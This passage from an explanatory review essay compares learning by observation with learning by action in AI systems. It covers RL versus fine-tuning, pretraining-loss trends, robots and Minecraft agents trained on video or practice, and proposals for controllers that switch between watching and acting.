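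The three-answer example suggests how gentler training can help. The damage comes from continuing to train towards certainty, which is unnecessary for the many tests that check only the model's most probable answer. If training on C stops at probabilities of 0.3 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.5 for C, the model passes such a test every time. Its divergence from the original is only 0.52, less than the rescaled model's.

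This reply refutes the claim that a model can avoid forgetting only by learning from its own attempts. The claim was already doubtful because SFT on well-chosen labels beat RL in *RL's Razor* itself. Learning from its own attempts still keeps a model close to its starting point without anyone having to choose the labels or tune the settings for it, which would be convenient for products that go on training after release. The link between divergence and forgetting also still holds, though Shenfeld and colleagues don't know what causes it and haven't tested it in the largest models.

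The dispute also remains unsettled for some tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues compared many settings for each method, so careless tuning is a less likely explanation for their results. Their largest gap was in mathematics, which was not among the new tasks in Joshi and colleagues' main experiments (chemistry, tool use and American bar exam questions).

### Does RL add abilities?

If RL reweights answers that a model already gives, it might make the model more reliable without teaching it anything new. Yue and colleagues (2025) argued this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave models many attempts at each problem, before and after RL, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The RL-trained models did better with a single attempt, but with enough attempts the original models solved more problems.

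To see how this can happen, suppose a model solves each of 100 problems 5% of the time. After RL, it solves 80 of them 90% of the time and the other 20 never. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5% to 72%. But given 100 attempts at each problem, the original model would solve about 99 of them at least once, while the trained model would solve only 80. The three-answer example shows the same tendency, since plain gradient steps make C, the rarer correct answer, even rarer.

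Two replies questioned how general the result was. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained for longer and on more varied tasks, and their model solved some problems that the original model had failed on every attempt. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) objected that a model given hundreds of attempts at a mathematics problem will sometimes reach the right number by faulty reasoning. When they counted only answers with sound reasoning, the RL-trained model stayed ahead of the base model.

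In long tasks, it is also hard to tell greater reliability from new ability. If a proof takes 100 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it will complete the proof about once in 38,000 attempts. If RL raises the rate to 99% per step, the model will succeed 37% of the time. RL may only have made familiar steps more reliable, but anyone who had tested the original model a few hundred times would have concluded that it couldn't do the proof.

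OpenAI and Anthropic published figures in late 2026 that bear on the same question at a much larger scale. The figures are for pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The loss on "chocolate" is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that word after "I really like", and the loss on a text is the average over all its tokens. A loss of 0.9 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 41%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

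Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on RL, because developers measure it at the end of pretraining. If models have equal losses but different abilities, something other than this loss must explain the difference. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese-language report on Kaplan's post, lists losses beside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

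| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4.5 was a better predictor than o3 but scored 12 points lower. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. Similarly, scores rose from 130 to 140.5 across Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, while loss stayed at 0.279.

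These comparisons are strong evidence that what happens after pretraining can greatly improve a model's performance in practice. They are weaker evidence about RL alone, since developers also use SFT at this stage, and reasoning models such as o1 and o3 write out long chains of thought before they answer. A single score also cannot show whether the original model would have found the same solutions in a thousand attempts. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) takes a position close to that of Yue and colleagues, writing that the various training methods are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data.

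The timing of progress loosely fits a large role for RL. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the original index grows almost twice as fast from April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and laboratories began to emphasise RL. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of short posts, observes that this speed-up was specific to OpenAI, and that Anthropic had one of similar size in late 2025. He asks whether Anthropic's came later simply because it started large-scale RL later. Others credit Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents that help with programming, and the dates alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

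### What produced the mathematics of 2026?

In 2026, OpenAI's models began to solve major open problems in mathematics. The published evidence points to pretraining at least as much as to RL as the cause, although RL is a plausible explanation because a computer can check and reward a proof. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI links the first groundbreaking results to a model with a loss of about 0.76, which is close to the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw guesses from the labels on OpenAI's chart that the model that solved "NS", apparently the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, was GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model with the same pretraining.

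So the models behind these results had learned unusually well from text before any RL. RL still matters, as o3 and GPT-4.5 show. Measuring how much pretraining and RL each contributed would require testing the same pretrained model on the same problems with and without RL, and the loss figures don't include that comparison.

### Is learning from text running out?

According to one account mentioned earlier, pretraining has used almost the entire internet, which would leave learning by action as the main source of further progress. For a while, OpenAI's losses seemed to fit this account. They fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and then changed little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees hardly any difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period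 came almost entirely from training after pretraining.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a study for the AI evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Getting from GPT-4's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's would have taken almost seven years at the old rate and would take about one at the new rate. The fit excludes an internal model with a loss of 0.732, lower than that of any model OpenAI has released.

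The decline in loss has sped up less at Anthropic than at OpenAI. The two companies' losses come from different data, so only the trends are comparable. 机器之心 describes the curve as turning steeply downwards in 2026. Among Anthropic's released models, the loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year, and Fable 5.2, the strongest model released since, has a loss of 0.237. The loss of its unreleased models fell faster, from 0.238 in August to 0.225 in November, or about 0.05 a year. That is about two and a half times the earlier rate, compared with seven times at OpenAI.

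This difference between the companies favours gw's explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. If gw is right, part of OpenAI's sudden improvement came from clearing a backlog, which it can do only once, whereas Anthropic had no such backlog and improved more evenly.

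The measurements have weaknesses too. OpenAI used a small set of its own program code, so the results are better evidence about predicting code than about predicting prose. A different mixture of training data could lower the loss on code in particular. Mowshowitz worries that the numbers may not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens, which affects any average per token. He also reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

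Ability also doesn't rise at a fixed rate as loss falls. The rise in the capability index did not speed up nearly as much as the fall in OpenAI's loss did. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Loss would not reflect this difference because it measures the prediction of one token at a time.

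Even so, both companies' models were still getting better at predicting text at the end of 2026, so learning by observation was still helping. This is possible even with a shortage of new human writing, because developers can also get more out of the text they have. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to measure how much better use of data had contributed. They combined the training methods of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public datasets of each year, trained small models on the combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better models and methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

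Data improved through larger collections and better selection, such as filters that predict which pages will help a model most. Patel and Han warn that selection may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. They also note that nobody can keep improving a fixed collection indefinitely.

Beyond that point, progress would depend more on model-generated text, which already made up about two thirds of the K2 team's pretraining data. Some of this text may record what earlier models learned by acting, in which case one model's attempts become the next model's observations. Patel and Han did not test how far generated text can extend a collection. They write that if it adds little, the main driver of progress in pretraining will stall, but they see no particular reason to expect this.

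## Robots and game-playing agents that watch first and act later

A language model reads text and acts by writing text, so its training data contain examples of the actions it needs to take. A robot that learns from videos has a harder problem. A video of a barista shows a hand locking a coffee holder into an espresso machine, but not the muscle commands that moved the hand. The robot could not use those commands anyway, because it has motors and a two-fingered gripper instead of muscles and a hand.

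Researchers deal with the actions missing from video in four main ways. A model can guess the actions, learn its own codes for them, or first learn how the world moves and later learn what its own actions do. People can also drive the robot by remote control, which records the right commands for that robot's body but takes an operator's time for every hour of data.

### Guessing which keys a player pressed

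The video game Minecraft poses only half of the problem, because human players and software agents can use the same mouse and keyboard. Players collect materials in a randomly generated world and craft them into better tools, and online videos of this lack only the record of key presses and mouse movements. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, describe how OpenAI used such videos:

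1. Paid players recorded 1,962 hours of play together with their key presses and mouse movements.
2. An inverse dynamics model learned from these recordings to work out each action from the frames before and after it.
3. This model labelled about 70,000 hours of online video, which the team had filtered from 270,000.
4. An agent learned by behaviour cloning to choose the labelled actions from the preceding frames alone. It then imitated a smaller set of videos about the start of the game.
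5. The agent practised in the game with RL, earning a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe.

The second step is much easier than the fourth. If a menu opens in the next frame, the player has just pressed the key for it, but predicting that key press requires guessing what the player wants. The inverse dynamics model got 90.6% of key presses right, and later tests suggested that 100 hours of recorded play might have been enough to train it.

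After imitating the general videos, the agent made an average of 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. It then practiced for 1.3 million ten-minute games, or roughly 200,000 hours. After this practice, it found diamonds in almost 20% of games and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players with the same goal found diamonds in 15% of games and made the pickaxe in 12%.

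Latent actions make it possible to start training without any recorded key presses. One network compresses the difference between two successive frames into a short code, and another predicts the second frame from the first frame and the code. The code is too short to describe the whole picture, so it tends to capture only what changed, such as "the hand moved left". A policy can learn from video which code usually comes next. According to Baker and colleagues, earlier work by Edwards and others then matched the codes to real actions using a small amount of interaction. In principle, latent actions also help when the robot's body differs from the one in the video, since a gripper can move left too. But the code may also capture changes that nobody commanded, such as a shaking camera.

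### Learning how the world moves first

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from Meta that was first trained on over a million hours of internet video, with no action data. The model saw videos with parts hidden and learned to predict a representation, or numerical summary, of the missing parts instead of their pixels. A representation can leave out details that are unpredictable and rarely matter, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree.

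The team then froze this part of the model and trained a smaller network on under 62 hours of recordings of a remote-controlled robot arm. This network predicts the next representation from the current one and a movement of the gripper. Its training used no information about what the operator was trying to do or whether the attempt had worked.

To use the robot, someone provides a photograph of the desired result. The system imagines the outcomes of many candidate actions and looks for the sequence a₁, …, a_T that minimises

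‖ẑ(a₁, …, a_T) − z_goal‖₁,

the total difference between the representation it predicts and that of the photograph. It carries out the first action, looks again and makes a new plan. In the reported speed test this took 16 seconds per action, compared with four minutes for a model that plans by generating video.

In two labs that did not appear in the training data, a robot controlled by V-JEPA 2 picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a model trained by behaviour cloning on many more robot recordings, succeeded in 15% and 10%. But V-JEPA 2 needed photographs of two intermediate stages as well as the final one, and the team had to try several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

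Its successor, *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), relies much more on recorded actions. It uses a newer version of the video encoder, and its action-dependent part was trained on 6,692 hours of robot activity, over a hundred times as much as before. Given only a photograph of the final result, the largest model grasped an object in 67% of trials, lifted one in 50% and completed pick-and-place in 27%. π0.5, a model that follows written instructions, scored 5%, 0% and 53% respectively. Zholus and colleagues suspect that π0.5 did badly at lifting because words like "lift" are rare in its training data.

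Dreamer 4 practises inside its world model. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play, including the players' actions. It learned to predict the next frames, then to imitate the players and predict rewards, and finally improved its policy by RL in games generated by the world model. The policy learned from the results of its own choices, but the world model predicted those results, so the practice added no new facts about Minecraft.

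In 1,000 hour-long games, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and found a diamond 0.7% of the time. It was the first agent to find diamonds without practicing in the real game. Hafner and colleagues write that it outperformed VPT's imitation-only agent. It used about 28 times less data than the 70,000 hours of video that OpenAI kept after filtering. The paper's figure of 100 times less counts all 270,000 hours that OpenAI found.

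### Robots that practise

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence that improves through its own attempts. It is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. It first learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot, then from further demonstrations of each task before practising it.

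To learn from an attempt, the system has to identify which actions helped. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a robot that can't insert a coffee holder because it gripped the holder at the wrong angle much earlier. A second network, the value function, therefore learns to predict how many steps remain until success, and gives failed attempts a very low value. An action that improves this prediction by more than a set amount is labeled "Advantage: positive" in the training data, and any other action is labeled "Advantage: negative". The policy trains on both kinds of action, with the label as part of its input. When the robot is operating, the policy always receives the positive label, so it can learn from bad actions without repeating them.

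Practice more than doubled successful completions per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except varied laundry. People still had to judge each attempt, reset the scene and sometimes take over to correct a mistake.

The company's next model needed less practice of its own. According to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the model performs many tasks as well as models fine-tuned for each one, including an espresso task that earlier specialists had learned with RL. It also folded T-shirts on a type of robot for which it had no folding data. Live in the Future reports that its training data included human videos and episodes that robots had collected autonomously, so part of what it observed was other systems' practice. Physical Intelligence has continued to work on RL, though, and in March 2026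 it announced a faster method of online RL for precise movements.

### Comparing the hours

| System | Hours of video without recorded actions | Hours of others' recorded actions | Own practice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT (2022) | About 70,000 | 1,962 | About 200,000 hours | Diamonds in almost 20% of ten-minute games |
| V-JEPA 2 (2025) | Over 1 million | Under 62 | None | Pick-and-place: cup 80%, box 65% |
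| Dreamer 4 (2025) | None | 2,541 | Only in its world model | Diamonds in 0.7% of hour-long games |
| π∗0.6 (2025) | Not stated; web images and text | Tens of thousands | 600 T-shirt and shorts attempts, about 33 hours at 200 seconds each | Over 90% success at folding them |
| RoboJEPA (2026) | Only through its video encoder | 6,692 | None | Grasp 67%, lift 50%, pick-and-place 27% |

These figures are weak evidence about the value of an hour of watching or acting, because the systems differ in task, size, team and much else. V-JEPA 2 reached 80% and RoboJEPA 27%, but V-JEPA 2 had photographs of the intermediate stages. VPT found diamonds far more often than Dreamer 4, and in shorter games, but it had more practice and more video. Separating the effects of watching and acting requires an ablation, which changes one part of a system and keeps the rest the same.

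### What changes when a system practises

In Baker and colleagues' tests, the agents that only imitated never crafted anything better than stone tools. The agent that only practised did even worse, and never learned to collect logs reliably. A player has to attack a tree for 60 steps in a row to get one log, which an agent pressing buttons at random would almost never do. An agent that began as the general video imitator and then trained with RL got as far as mining iron ore and building furnaces. The agent reached diamonds only when it had also imitated the videos about the start of the game before RL. Progress stalled without a penalty for moving away from the imitator, probably because the agent forgot later skills while practising the first ones.

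An agent can still learn the task by acting alone if the conditions are easier. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that an earlier Dreamer found diamonds without human data in every training run, within 100 million steps (about 1,400 hours of play at 20 steps a second). Its controls were simpler than a mouse and keyboard.

Hafner and colleagues measured how many recorded actions a world model needs. They trained it on all 2,541 hours of video but included the actions for only part of them. On two measures of image accuracy, 100 hours of actions gave 85% and 100% of the benefit of having them all. When the actions came only from Minecraft's ordinary landscapes, the model still got 76% and 80% of the benefit in two very different-looking regions for which it had only video. This test measured predicted images, however, and the agent that found diamonds had the actions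 for every hour of video.

For π∗0.6, the clearest test of practice is folding T-shirts and shorts, because the robots got no human corrections. Two rounds of 300 attempts increased successful completions per hour by 50%. In a stricter test, where a shirt's collar had to face up, the starting policy often failed, but two rounds of 600 attempts raised success to 97%. These tests don't compare practice with an equal amount of extra demonstration. More recordings can also help. Physical Intelligence found that adding data from Weave, a partner company, to pretraining reduced missed grasps by 42% in a laundry model that was then trained only with SFT. The training method matters too, since two other RL methods struggled to improve the folding policy with the same practice data.

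*Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov, 2026) compares SFT, RL and combinations of them in OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, controlling a simulated robot. The tests cover familiar scenes and scenes with unfamiliar images, instructions or movements.

| Training | Familiar scenes | Unfamiliar scenes, average | Unfamiliar images | Unfamiliar movements |
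|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on 2,000 demonstrations | 82% | 62% | 74% | 46% |
| RL, 1 million steps | 75% | 64% | 65% | 67% |
| RL, 2 million steps | 92% | 77% | 76% | 82% |
| RL starting from the SFT model, 1 million steps | 87% | 69% | 78% | 51% |
| RL guided by the SFT model, 1 million steps | 93% | 77% | 76% | 79% |

Practice helped most with unfamiliar movements and hardly at all with unfamiliar images, probably because trying different movements shows the model what they do, while the demonstrations had already taught it to recognise the objects. With only a million steps, reinforcement learning (RL) alone was barely better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in unfamiliar scenes and worse in familiar ones.

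Guidance from the SFT model halved the practice needed. Training penalized the guided version for choosing differently from the SFT model, and the penalty faded to zero after 300,000 steps. Simply starting RL from the SFT model worked less well, particularly for unfamiliar movements. Poyarkov and colleagues suggest that the model had become harder to change. They used only one or two training runs per method, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

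### The case for video and the case for interaction

Yann LeCun, a co-author of *V-JEPA 2*, thinks a system should learn most of its world model by watching. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he argues that the important step is to find a representation that keeps what is predictable and drops the rest. Astronomers could only watch the planets, for example, but the planets' strange paths became much easier to predict once people described them as orbits around the Sun. In his view, a system that can also predict the effects of its actions can then plan for new situations, whereas a language model needs training for each kind of situation.

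The review *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) cites some support for the first part. In one study, learning to predict, rather than learning to reconstruct images, gave video models internal features that carried information about actions. Dreamer 4's success with 100 hours of actions also suggests that video can supply most of a world model.

LeCun doesn't think watching is enough. He points out that babies throw toys from their high chairs to see whether everything falls, and says AI systems should likewise try actions whose outcomes they can't predict. So his disagreement with researchers who emphasise interaction is mostly about how much of it a system needs, and when.

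The RL researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, cited by Dupoux and colleagues, object that a system without interaction cannot learn anything beyond current human knowledge. Amin and colleagues argue that an imitator can at best match its demonstrations, while a robot that practises can correct its own mistakes and become faster than a human operator.

I find the practical objection stronger, because it applies to world models too. A planner that compares hundreds of simulated actions may choose one that looks good only because the model mispredicts its outcome, much as offline Q-learning overestimates the value of actions missing from its data. Assran and colleagues limited each of V-JEPA 2's movements to about 13 centimetres because larger ones were unusual in the training data. More computing power may not solve this, since Zholus and colleagues estimate that RoboJEPA's prediction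 error is already close to the lowest it can reach with its current data and training method. A useful next experiment would retrain RoboJEPA on its own failed attempts and compare the result with training on the same number of extra hours from other robots.

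## Switching between watching and acting during operation

Engineers decided when VPT stopped imitating players and started practising, and when V-JEPA 2 moved on from internet video to recordings of a robot arm. Dupoux and colleagues want AI systems to make such decisions themselves during operation. In their design, published in March 2026, System A learns from observation, System B learns from action, and System M, the meta-controller, routes data between them. They have not built a working system.

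### What the controller reads and commands

Systems A and B are meant to help each other. A learns by watching to describe the world compactly and predict what will happen next, so B has less to learn by trial and error. A's prediction errors can also be used to reward B for exploring things A can't yet predict. B affects what A sees, either by pointing the camera where A would learn most or by carrying out its own tasks.

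M receives a few summary signals and maps them to commands, much as a policy maps states to actions. It does not process images or motor commands. Dupoux and colleagues compare it to the control software of a computer network, which directs traffic but doesn't carry it. Its input signals fall into three kinds, all of which also affect learning in animals.

| Kind of signal | Examples | A response in animals |
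|---|---|---|
| Epistemic (how well the system is predicting and learning) | Confidence, prediction error, novelty | Mammals, birds and insects explore more after an unexpected outcome |
| Species-specific (situations that an inborn detector recognises) | A direct gaze, an approaching object | Infants generalise more from what an adult shows them when the adult looks at them and speaks in a high voice |
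| Somatic (the state of the body) | Energy level, pain | Pain interrupts whatever the animal was planning to do |

M connects and disconnects the inputs and outputs of A and B, and controls whether each one learns or runs without learning. M can also give them targets or internal rewards, and retrieve past experience from a memory.

Suppose a robot with this design is learning to use an espresso machine. M first lets B move the arm while A learns what the movements do. When a barista comes into view, M sends the camera images to A, which works out what the barista is changing and which of the robot's own movements would have the same effect. M then has B practise those movements. At night, M disconnects the camera and motors and trains both systems on the day's recordings, as animals seem to do in their sleep.

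### A controller that stays fixed for life

Dupoux and colleagues want A and B to keep learning throughout an agent's life, but M to stay fixed. M would be a table of rules for when to explore, plan and act. They take the idea of a fixed M from evolution, which gives animals much of their nervous system at birth.

M needs reliable signals from A and B, but A and B can't learn well until M directs them. Evolution also suggests a solution to this problem, which is for the agent to start life with a working M that relies on simple signals. Newborns' preference for faces, for example, is little more than a preference for a dark T shape on a light background.

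In response to the objection that people learn how to learn, for instance at school, Dupoux and colleagues argue that a fixed M could support this by recognising when someone is teaching and sending the lesson to A or B. Researchers have also described at least 26 human strategies for learning from others, such as copying the majority or copying successful people. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* raises a related difficulty by arguing that people could acquire many of these strategies through ordinary learning from rewards. That learning mechanism could itself be inborn, so this is a better argument against a long list of hardwired rules than against a fixed M.

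To produce M, Dupoux and colleagues propose an optimisation at two levels. A set of numbers φ, which plays the part of a genome, determines the starting state of all three systems:

A₀, B₀, M = Init(φ).

During the agent's life, A and B change through contact with the environment, under M's direction:

Aᵢ₊₁, Bᵢ₊₁ = Update(M, Aᵢ, Bᵢ, environment).

M has no index because it never changes. At the end of each life, a function written by people evaluates the agent's performance, and the outer optimisation adjusts φ to improve it. People would have to design only this function and the environments.

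The obvious problem is the amount of computation, because a whole life gives the outer level only one data point. Dupoux and colleagues expect it to need millions of simulated lives. If one life took an hour on one computer, a million lives would take 114 years, or about six weeks on a thousand computers. The simulations would also have to be realistic and varied enough for the resulting M to work in the real world. Dupoux and colleagues suggest starting with simple, predictable environments. They think autonomous learning across a broad range of tasks is "probably decades away", but they don't explain how they arrived at this estimate.

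### When to stop watching

A small example shows what a switching rule has to do. Suppose an espresso machine has five up-or-down switches, and only one of the 32 combinations works. If all 32 are equally likely, finding the right one takes log₂ 32 = 5 bits of information, or one bit per switch. An agent can watch a video that shows the correct positions of the three front switches in its first minute and nothing useful after that. It can also test one switch a minute, using a light that shows whether that switch is right.

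| Strategy | Time to find the combination |
|---|---|
| Watch for one minute, then test the other two switches | 3 minutes |
| Watch until a whole minute teaches nothing, then test | 4 minutes |
| Watch for three minutes, then test | 5 minutes |
| Only test | 5 minutes |
| Only watch | Never |

A sensible rule is to choose whichever activity will provide more information in the next minute. Watching provides 3 bits in the first minute and testing provides 1, so the agent should watch. After that, watching provides nothing, so the agent should test. But to follow this rule, the agent has to predict how much it will learn. If it can only notice afterwards that a minute was wasted, it takes four minutes instead of three. If a schedule makes it watch for too long, it may do no better than an agent that never watches.

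Watching first also helps the agent choose its tests. If it began by testing two of the front switches, it would learn only one new thing from the video. It would need two minutes for these tests, one for the video and two for the switches at the back, or five in total.

The choice of signal also affects when a controller stops watching. Suppose the video turns into random static after the first minute. A controller that reads prediction error may keep watching forever, because static can't be predicted and the error stays high. One that measures how quickly its predictions improve will stop once they stop improving. Dupoux and colleagues include both signals in their list of what M might read. A more general obstacle, described in the dissertation *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (2026), is that current AI systems are often bad at judging their own confidence and noticing their own errors,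 so they can't reliably decide when to change strategy.

### A tournament of copiers and innovators

Researchers have compared many switching rules in a simple simulated world. Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2010), in *Why Copy Others?*, offered a prize of €10,000 for the best rule and received 104 entries. The world had 100 possible behaviours, most of them with low payoffs, and the payoffs changed from time to time. In each round an agent made one of three moves:

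- Innovate: learn a random new behaviour and its exact payoff.
- Observe: see what another agent is doing and roughly how well it pays, with some risk of error.
- Exploit: perform a known behaviour and collect its payoff.

Only Exploit earned anything, so an agent gave up a payoff in every round it spent learning. Each agent had a 1 in 50 chance of dying per round, and the agents with the highest average payoffs were the most likely to leave offspring, which usually inherited their rule. A rule's score was its share of the population near the end of the simulation. The tournament therefore resembled the outer level of Dupoux and colleagues' proposal, because each agent's rule stayed fixed for life and selection happened between lives, although people wrote the rules the agents followed.

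The two best rules learned almost entirely by observing, although the organisers, like most theory, had expected a mixture of copying and innovating to win. When Rendell and colleagues changed the winner so that it could learn only by innovating, it came last among the ten finalists. The success of observing was surprising because it took as long as innovating and was less accurate. In the first stage, agents learned no new behaviour from 53% of their Observe moves, mostly because they already knew the behaviour they saw.

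Copying worked because agents that exploit usually perform the best behaviour they know, so copiers learned behaviours that had already been selected. The tournament drew payoffs from an exponential distribution. If the mean payoff is 1, an innovator learns a random behaviour with an average payoff of 1, while someone who copies the best behaviour of an agent that knows five gets about 2.3 on average. When Rendell and colleagues changed the simulation so that copiers no longer benefited from this selection, copying did badly.

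Timing mattered as well. Successful rules spent little time learning and did most of it just after payoffs had dropped, which was a sign that the world had changed. The top two also trusted old information less. They estimated the current value of a behaviour as

w(1 − p)ⁱ + w̄(1 − (1 − p)ⁱ),

where w is the payoff the agent remembers from i rounds ago, w̄ is the average payoff of all behaviours, and p is the chance per round that a payoff changes. With w = 10, w̄ = 2 and p = 0.1, the estimate is 6.7 after five rounds and 3.0 after twenty. The winning rule used a similar calculation to compare what an agent could expect to earn from more learning and from continuing to exploit.

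Copying depended on other agents to supply new behaviours. When copying never produced errors, rules that only copied did poorly in a population of their own kind because no agent discovered anything new. The rules that did best in the tournament also tended to produce lower average payoffs when every agent used them. A rule that wins by evolution can therefore be bad for the group, which matters for a proposal that would produce M by a similar process.

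*The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* (Miu, Rendell and colleagues, 2024) describes a second tournament, which added a move that improved a behaviour the agent already knew. Copying was still the most efficient way to learn, and refining generally wasn't worthwhile. But refining only under certain conditions worked best while behaviours were still improving, and simple copying did well once behaviours were highly refined.

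Flexibility seems to matter more for people. *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain* studied people competing on a complex task who could copy the leader's entry or create a new one. Those who nearly always copied or nearly always innovated did relatively badly, and the best performers mixed the two. A tournament agent could use a copied behaviour immediately, but in real problems the copier often has to understand and adapt it.

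### Agents that carry on after the expert leaves

In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind trained agents to learn from an expert within a single episode. The agents had to visit coloured spheres in a simulated landscape in the right order, gaining a point for each correct sphere and losing one for each mistake. The order changed every episode, and an agent could find it by trial and error or by following an expert that visited the spheres in the right order.

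The agents trained by reinforcement learning, with scripted programs as experts. During training, the expert disappeared at random times, and an agent that had paid attention could keep scoring without it. The agents also had a memory, and an extra training task, predicting the expert's position, taught them to notice the expert. Agents that lacked the memory, the extra task or the expert scored nothing.

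To measure how much the expert helped, the team compared the agent's score with the expert present throughout (A_full), for the first half only (A_half) and not at all (A_solo):

½ (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ (A_half − A_solo)/E,

where E is the expert's own score. An agent that follows perfectly but is lost without the expert gets 0.75, while an agent that also remembers the whole route gets 1. An agent that ignores the expert gets 0.

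After training, the agents could follow an expert in new landscapes and then repeat the route from memory, without further changes to their weights. They kept going for several times the length of the demonstration. They could also learn from a human player, though the team tested only one, a colleague.

In 1,000 trials, every solution the agents completed went round in the direction the expert had shown, although the reverse direction earned just as much. They also kept following a wrong route after the expert had left, even though they lost points by doing so. They switched from following to remembering because the expert disappeared, not because they had judged that they had learned enough or that the expert was unreliable. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training with experts of varying quality, so that agents learn whom to copy and when to explore for themselves.

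In a small, empty landscape, one version of the agent first learned to follow the expert, then to remember the route, and finally to work out by itself, through trial and error, the order in which to visit the spheres. It became more efficient than the expert, which went through the centre of every sphere when touching the edge was enough. An agent trained without an expert learned to avoid the spheres. Watching was therefore a useful step towards learning by action, but the agent went through these stages over a long period of training, not while in use.

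Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues (2021), in *When should agents explore?*, studied a different switch, between exploring and exploiting. Most RL agents explore by mixing random actions into their normal behaviour. If one action in ten is random, ten random actions in a row will happen about once in ten billion attempts, so the agent rarely gets far from its usual path. An agent that can turn exploration on for a while can easily get further. Pîslar and colleagues tested agents that switched modes during Atari games, comparing different durations for each mode and different triggers for switching. But both modes are forms of acting, so the agents never had to decide whether to watch someone else.

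### Switching between demonstrations and attempts in training

Several methods for training language models choose between SFT and RL based on how well the model is doing. When every attempt at a problem fails, the model learns nothing from RL, as in the K2 team's training, but a demonstration can still help. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) proposes Hybrid Post-Training, which therefore switches between SFT and RL depending on the share of the model's attempts that are correct.

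Other methods make the transition more gradual. *Step-wise Adaptive Integration of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning for Task-Specific LLMs* (2025) describes a method that recalculates the balance between SFT and RL at every step from measurements of the model's training state. The paper also discusses a fixed schedule that moves smoothly from SFT to RL, but argues that this schedule can't adjust if training goes differently than expected.

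*Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling* (2025) gives the model the beginning of a demonstration and lets it write the rest. Training reinforces the demonstrated part to the extent that it improves on the results the model gets alone. The model therefore learns mostly from the demonstration on hard problems, where it helps a lot, and mostly from its own attempts on easy ones. The gap between the results with and without help shrinks as the model improves.

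*Beyond Two-Stage Training* (2025) explains what is wrong with switching only once. On school mathematics problems, a model trained with RL alone improved slowly because it had to explore a lot. A model that began with SFT started well, but its advantage faded once the demonstrations stopped. The order still matters. In *ACLArena* (2026), RL on search tasks without SFT first made the model's outputs less likely to have a valid format.

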